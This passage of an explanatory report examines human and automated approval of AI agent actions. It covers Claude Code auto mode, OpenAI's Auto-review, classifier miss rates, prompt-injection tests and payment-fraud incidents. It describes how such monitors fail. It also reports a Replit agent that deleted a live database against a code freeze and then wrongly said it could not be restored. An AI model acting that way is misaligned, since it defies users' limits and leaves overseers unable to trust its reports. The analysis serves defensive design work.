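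Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, making the safe choice a prominent button and putting the option to continue behind a link. Felt and colleagues reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that nearly 30% more of all users turned back with the new design, but that they had failed to make the warning well understood.

Steering people towards turning back works for browser warnings because turning back is nearly always safe. Steering them towards refusal works less well for approval gates, since most of an agent's requests are harmless and refusing them would stop the work. Agents also ask for approval far more often than browsers show warnings. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) say research on browser and security dialogs shows that presentation affects how people respond, but that repeated exposure can reduce their attention.

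### What Claude Code users approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and reject 3%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests:

- **Standing permissions.** By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow, for instance, any Python program, which amounts to much the same thing. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.
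- **Requests turned off.** A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission requests. In total, 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python".

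The 97% rate covers only the decisions that people still make, because an action that runs under a standing rule produces no request. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If so, someone who clicks "don't ask again" in a moment of impatience can create a permanent rule.

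### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

An approval rate depends on the requests as well as on the person. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *m* the share of bad requests that the person misses, and *f* the share of good requests that the person refuses. The approval rate is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *bm*.

An approval rate alone does not show how accurately someone reviews requests. If 3% of requests are bad, a person who never makes a mistake approves 97%. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a person who misses 86% of the bad requests and refuses 3% of the good ones for unrelated reasons, such as a change of mind, also approves 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not tire, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

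Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve by reflex. Its experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of this, because most of them approved a command they should have refused.

Developers' own accounts also suggest inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

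Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). Wu and colleagues still found this gap after adjusting for how much people used agents, but it does not show that knowing about such problems makes people careless. The researchers also discarded 251 responses because people had finished too quickly, which may have removed some careless developers along with the fake entries.

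### What the contrast with plans suggests

Users rejected 39% of plans, so the same product can get people to object. A plan describes the task in the user's own terms and arrives before there is any work to throw away. A permission request often interrupts something else to show a technical command.

The two rates measure different kinds of decisions, however. Claude Code's button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. Many rejections are therefore probably requests for revision, not refusals on safety grounds. People who ask for a plan have also shown that they want to review one.

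In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Asked where they wanted the agent to check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. These answers favour having the agent ask about the direction of a task and about a few serious actions, and less often about other things.

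Approving a plan cannot replace approving a serious action, because the plan does not restrict what the agent does next. An owner who approves a plan to "pay this week's supplier invoices" has not checked Alder Print's account number. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan also passes later actions to an automated reviewer, so the user may make no further decisions after accepting the plan.

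### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. According to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as an optional research preview for Team customers and became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's November documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations with special settings for US health data.

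In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the rules that the user or employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules while auto mode is on, since they would let the riskiest commands avoid review.
2. It permits most actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder.
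3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews nearly everything else. In the design Anthropic described at launch, a fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about anything the first stage flagged, and can let it through.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user.

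The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps persuasive text away from it. Removing the agent's explanation similarly protected the most trusting simulated approver in the ASU tests. When Anthropic's engineers included the excluded text, the classifier did worse on their tests.

A user can clear most blocks by requesting the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to clean up a code repository does not authorise the agent to overwrite its history, but a specific instruction to overwrite it does. The classifier also enforces limits such as "wait until I review", but it can lose them when the program shortens a long conversation, so a "deny" rule is more dependable.

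By default, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other absolute bans, but anyone who replaces the built-in list without keeping its defaults removes this one.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. If nobody is present to answer, the action does not run.

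### The classifier's errors

Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Real excesses missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

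The second stage reduces interruptions from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the classifier miss more of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which is a failure of effect binding.

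Anthropic later commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

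In another commissioned evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, since the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks. Even with no reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

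Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

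These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many it flagged in each mode. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, which would reverse the comparison.

Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. That could produce a gap between the two methods even if they worked equally well. The grading is also uncertain, because a model had to infer what each user wanted. Anthropic does not say how many of the harmful actions under manual approval ran because of a standing permission, without the user being asked.

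The comparison gives no sign that auto mode caused more serious harm in the sessions Anthropic examined, but it cannot show that switching a given user to auto mode would cut that harm by more than half.

### OpenAI's reviewer and other agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Its Auto-review feature, released in April 2026, reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

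In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that exceeded an agent's instructions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only some kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. They also found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

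In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer made a large difference here, unlike in the Claude results. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its guide to the feature as of May 2026, describes several differences from Anthropic's design.

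| Feature | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Most reads and project edits, and actions under narrow "allow" rules | Actions that the sandbox already permits |
| Text the reviewer reads | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
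| Result of reaching the limit | Returns to manual approval | Stops the current turn |
| How a user can overrule a refusal | Name the exact action, except where a ban is absolute | Approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The extra text gives OpenAI's reviewer more context, such as where a file came from. It also exposes the reviewer to material that an attacker may have written.

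Other products have adopted similar designs. In the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, *Auto Mode* describes a mode that uses a two-stage classifier, suspends broad "allow" rules and keeps manual confirmation for actions under "ask" rules. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the same mechanism in the company's browser agent, where a classifier checks steps such as opening a new website or typing into a page against the user's original request.

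Wang and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The changes above have since made that claim out of date. If vendors' choices were good evidence for keeping people involved, their move to automated review would now be evidence against it.

### Tired people or another fallible model

The case for automated review rests on how people behave in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and it offers an even larger improvement for the quarter of sessions that started with approval requests turned off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than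 constant approval requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate its reviewer. The danger depends on how often the same text misleads both. Suppose an injected instruction misleads each of them 10% of the time. Both fail in 1% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% if the same texts mislead both, in which case the reviewer adds nothing. Anthropic withholds web pages and files from the classifier, which should reduce this overlap, but the classifier and the agent are both Claude models and may share other blind spots. Both also lack any facts that the owner has not supplied.

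The first position is stronger for routine coding, where the realistic alternative is a person who barely reads the requests, than for a rare, serious action that a person would examine properly. Anthropic's engineers similarly describe auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Willison would rely less on either kind of approval and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he asks for more independent evidence that it resists prompt injection.

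*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Automated review could widen the transparency gap, since users no longer see most of the decisions made for them.

### Actions that vendors still reserve for people

Even with requests turned off, Claude Code keeps a short list of actions that it does not approve automatically. These include:

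- actions that match an "ask" rule written by the user
- connected services for which an employer requires approval
- tools whose makers have marked them as needing a person's response
- commands that it recognises as deleting critical locations, such as the user's home folder.

In auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval in the terminal before deleting a critical location, and it refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. A newer setting lets users remove this request in the mode that bypasses permissions.

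Codex asks the user directly before an agent operates a new application through the Computer Use feature. According to Anthropic's support guide, the company's browser agent requires approval for every action on certain websites.

Claude Code's list does not name payments. A firm that wants its owner to decide on the Alder Print invoice has to write an "ask" rule for the payment tool, or choose a tool whose maker has marked it as needing a person. The request then appears in Claude Code's interface, usually on the computer where the agent runs, so it has no trusted path.

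## Incidents and what they show about approval

Usage records show how many decisions people made, but rarely what each one led to. Investigations of thefts and accidents often trace a decision to its result, sometimes with court evidence or forensic work. Two bank frauds, a cryptocurrency theft and the deletion of a database show different ways approval can fail. Only the database deletion involved an AI agent. In the other three cases, malicious software came between a person and a payment, much like the hostile agent that Breckenridge and colleagues assume.

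### Patco Construction, 2009

Patco Construction, a small builder in Maine, paid its staff each week through Ocean Bank's website. *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in the company's case against the bank, describes how the bank checked who was making a payment. An employee entered a company password and a personal one, and sometimes answered security questions. Under the contract, using the password counted as proof that Patco had authorised a payment.

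The answers weren't tied to an amount or a payee, so the same ones could approve any payment. The bank also made them easier to steal in June 2008, when it lowered the amount that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1. Patco's staff then typed the same answers with every payment, which gave malware that records keystrokes many more chances to capture them.

Over seven days in May 2009, thieves with the right passwords and security answers ordered six payments, totaling $588,851.26, to people Patco had never paid. Nobody at Patco saw a request or approved a payment. The bank treated the correct answers as approval and sent the money.

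The bank's software scored the risk of each payment from 0 to 1,000. The thieves' payments scored between 563 and 790, while Patco's own had usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank looked at these scores, and a high score only triggered the same questions. If the bank had asked a person to review every payment that scored above 750, the software's high-risk mark, it would still have missed at least two of the thieves' six payments, which scored 720 and 563. A limit equal to Patco's largest payroll payment, $36,634.74, would have stopped all six.

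Patco learned of the thefts from a notice that arrived by post six days after the first payment. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, partly because some of the thieves' account numbers were invalid. That left Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

Under US commercial law, a bank normally bears the cost of a business payment that the customer did not authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if it followed an agreed security procedure that was "commercially reasonable". A lower court found that Ocean Bank's procedure met this standard, but the appeals court disagreed in July 2012. It stressed that the bank's failures collectively, rather than any single one, made the procedure unreasonable.

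The appeals court did not order the bank to pay, because it did not decide what duties Patco had. The two sides then settled for about $390,000, according to the law firm Mintz (2012). *Bank Agrees to Reimburse Hacking Victim $300K in Precedent-Setting Case* (Zetter, 2012) reported that the settlement covered Patco's whole loss and about $45,000 in interest.

Ocean Bank had changed its practice long before the ruling. In late 2009, its staff began to review high-risk payments, and the bank later adopted a policy of calling customers about unusual ones. A phone call lets the bank ask a person about a particular payment through a separate channel, which the security questions did not.

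### Eurograbber, 2012

Many European banks confirmed every payment through a separate channel by sending a text message with the payment details and a code. In the thefts known as Eurograbber, malware infected both the computer and the phone, so the thieves could confirm their own payments.

Check Point, one of the two security companies that uncovered the thefts, reports in *Eurograbber Attack* that the customers approved nothing and did not know that money was leaving their accounts. The banks received valid codes and executed the payments. Greer-King writes in *Inside Eurograbber* that the payments looked perfectly legitimate to the banks.

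Check Point and its partner Versafe estimated that over 30,000 customers lost more than 36 million euros in total, or about 1,200 euros each. Single transfers ranged from 500 to 250,000 euros, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus malware throws €36+ million lightning bolt across Europe*. Both companies sold security products, so they had an interest in publicising a large figure.

*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports that many German banks were moving from texted codes to a handheld card reader with its own screen and keypad. The customer inserts a bank card, enters some of the payment details on the reader, and copies the resulting code into the computer. The code is valid only for those details. The reader is much harder to infect than a phone because it cannot install new software.

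The reader cost about 15 euros. An older design for a similar purpose cost more than 200 euros, and few banks, if any, adopted it. Alhanahnah and Chadwick estimate that Eurograbber's thefts came to about one euro per online banking customer in the euro area, so an expensive device would have cost far more than the fraud it prevented.

### The Bybit theft, February 2025

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain held the ether and required signatures from at least three authorised people to spend it, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers reviewed each transaction on the website of Safe, the company that supplied the program. CriptoNoticias reported that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the theft happened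 while they were signing with a Ledger hardware wallet.

The attack began more than two weeks before the theft:

- **4 February.** Intruders gained access to a Safe developer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), which cites Safe's investigation with the security firm Mandiant.
- **19 February.** The intruders altered Safe's website so that it would misrepresent transactions from Bybit's wallet.
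- **21 February.** Bybit's staff began a routine transfer to a wallet for everyday use, and the altered website replaced it with a different transaction. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* gives the time as 14:13:35 UTC, based on forensic reports.

In a statement that day, Bybit (2025) said it had detected the unauthorised activity at about 12:30 UTC, which would be before the theft. The forensic time is more credible because it comes from a later investigation and is exact to the second.

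The website probably showed the signers the transfer they expected, but their hardware wallets received a different transaction. The content of the wallets' screens is less certain. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed two possibilities. A wallet that supported structured messages would have shown the actual transaction as technical fields, and any other wallet would have prompted the signer to approve data the wallet could not interpret.

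Even the true fields would have been hard to understand, because the most important difference was in a setting that most people would not recognise and the rest looked much like an ordinary transfer. Bybit's signers had also approved a legitimate transaction of a similar form in January.

At least three people therefore approved a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers then emptied it. The signatures were genuine and the program on the blockchain executed exactly what had been signed, so effect binding worked as intended. It could not prevent the theft because the signers had misunderstood the action.

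Requiring several signatures didn't help much either, because the signers all relied on the same website. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found the altered code on every computer involved in the signing, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

The attackers took 401,347 ether and some related tokens. Bybit first valued the loss at more than $1.5 billion, but its later half-year review (2025) gave $1.4 billion. Communications of the ACM gives $1.46 billion. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

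Bybit covered the loss itself, with the help of a loan. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and other companies had frozen another $30.5 million. Together these come to about 5% of the stolen money.

### Who was responsible at Bybit

Bybit (2025) announced on 27 February that two forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Safe acknowledged the attack on its developer's computer but, according to The Block, said its front end, source code and blockchain programs were unaffected. The claim about the front end is hard to reconcile with Sygnia's finding that the signers' browsers had loaded altered code from Safe's cloud storage.

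Rivas and colleagues also criticise the signers for trusting the website and not carefully checking what they signed. Trail of Bits, a security company that audits blockchain software, agrees in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that failing to verify on a separate device was an immediate cause. But it considers such checks unrealistic for most people, because a rigorous comparison across several devices takes minutes per transaction.

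That argument is good for ordinary users but weaker for a company moving a large part of its customers' money. A few minutes would have been little time to spend on this transfer. The signers would still have needed a second computer that could decode the transaction without relying on Safe's website, and someone who could understand the result.

### Changes to wallets and signing since the theft

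Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe's service now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match it. But a compromised website could still show a false description of a transaction whose signature is valid.

Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reports nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. Security specialists now supervise the whole signing process. Bybit also expanded its use of hardware security modules and multi-party computation, a method that lets several machines sign together without any one holding the complete key.

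The measures that protect keys would not have stopped this theft, because the attackers obtained valid signatures without stealing a key. Supervision is more relevant, but only if the specialists check the transaction without relying on the website the signers used.

Trail of Bits promotes ERC-7730, the standard for readable signing requests, as a way to make the device's own screen more useful. Developers previously had to build a dedicated Ledger app to explain their transactions, and fewer than 200 such apps existed as of June 2025. With ERC-7730, a developer can write a display file in a few hours. Ledger's security team reviews each file for misleading descriptions before wallets use it, so owners have to trust those reviews. Ledger plans to transfer the collection of files to a foundation.

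Rivas and colleagues suggest limiting what the wallet can do. Bybit used a general-purpose program that could run other code, although it mostly needed to send money. A simpler program would have made this attack impossible. Attackers could still have tried to change the recipient, but a hardware wallet can display the new one clearly, and a list of permitted recipients would block the transfer even if nobody noticed the change.

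They also suggest checking each transaction against fixed rules. The check would work only if signing required it or the program that holds the money enforced it. Safe's program let anyone with enough valid signatures submit the transaction, so attackers could have bypassed a check that Bybit made only before submission.

### An agent deletes a production database, July 2025

The deletion by Replit's coding agent shows what can happen when there is no gate. SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, briefly describes the incident. By the ninth day, the agent had repeatedly been told not to change the code. But this "freeze" existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent's credential gave it access to both the test database and the live one.

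The agent ran a command that altered the structure of the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Nobody had seen or approved the change. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but a restore succeeded. If the user had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent.

The course uses the case to teach stricter controls, including separate credentials, rules enforced in code and approval of the exact change. Its account and the one by Wang and colleagues are second-hand, but both identify the agent's access to live data as part of the problem.

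An approval prompt might not have been enough either. The command was `npm run db:push`, which contains no reference to deletion, and its effect depends on the project's files and the state of the database. A useful prompt would have had to state that the command would erase live records.

### Where each approval failed

The cases differ in whether the main failure was in what the person saw, what the approval covered or what the system executed.

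| Case | Main point of failure | What went wrong | Safeguard that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patco | What the approval covered | The same answers could approve any payment | A code tied to one amount and payee |
| Eurograbber | What the person saw | Malware controlled the phone that should have shown the payment | A separate device that cannot install software |
| Bybit | What the person saw | The website was false and the device was hard to read | A readable trusted display, or a wallet with fewer powers |
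| Replit | What the system executed | The agent made a change that nobody had approved | A gate between the agent and live data |

The categories overlap. Patco's staff also saw no request, and the thieves in both bank frauds could supply the approval themselves. A code tied to each payment would have fixed the weakness in Patco's case, but Eurograbber shows that such a code fails if the thieves control the phone that receives it.

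Bybit was the only case where people made a decision about the harmful action. In the other three cases, nobody received a request they could have refused, so more careful users would not have helped at the moment of approval. The experiments on attention therefore address only one of the ways these approvals failed.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often approval works, because companies rarely publish the losses they prevented. Suppose an approval gate stops 99 forged payments and lets one through. If only the loss becomes public, the gate looks the same as one that received a single forged payment and let it through.

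Even the number of victims does not show how many thefts the texted codes prevented. It gives only a rough estimate of the share of customers who lost money. If a tenth of the euro area's 332 million people banked online, as Alhanahnah and Chadwick assume, Eurograbber affected about one online customer in 1,100.

Serious cases are also more likely to receive a detailed investigation. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) places Bybit in a pattern with thefts of $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital. These three thefts show that the threat recurs, but not how often companies with several signers lose money.

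Early accounts of an incident can be wrong about the cause. Four days after the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits wrote that attackers had compromised the signers' devices. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, samczsun describes making the same assumption while helping with the response, before investigators traced the attack to Safe. The mistake matters for approval design because replacing the signers' computers would not have corrected a false website.

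The cause of an incident sometimes stays uncertain. Patco's consultant found traces of password-stealing malware, but a security scan had deleted the file that could have shown what the malware captured. The bank disputed that malware was responsible, and the parties settled before a court decided whether it was.

Claims about what would have prevented a loss are uncertain too. Patco's expert testified that her other banking clients with the same software used manual reviews or some other extra protection. Her testimony shows that such measures were practical, but not how many frauds they caught. Estimating that would require banks to publish how many payments they held for review, how many of those were fraudulent and how many frauds they discovered only after paying.
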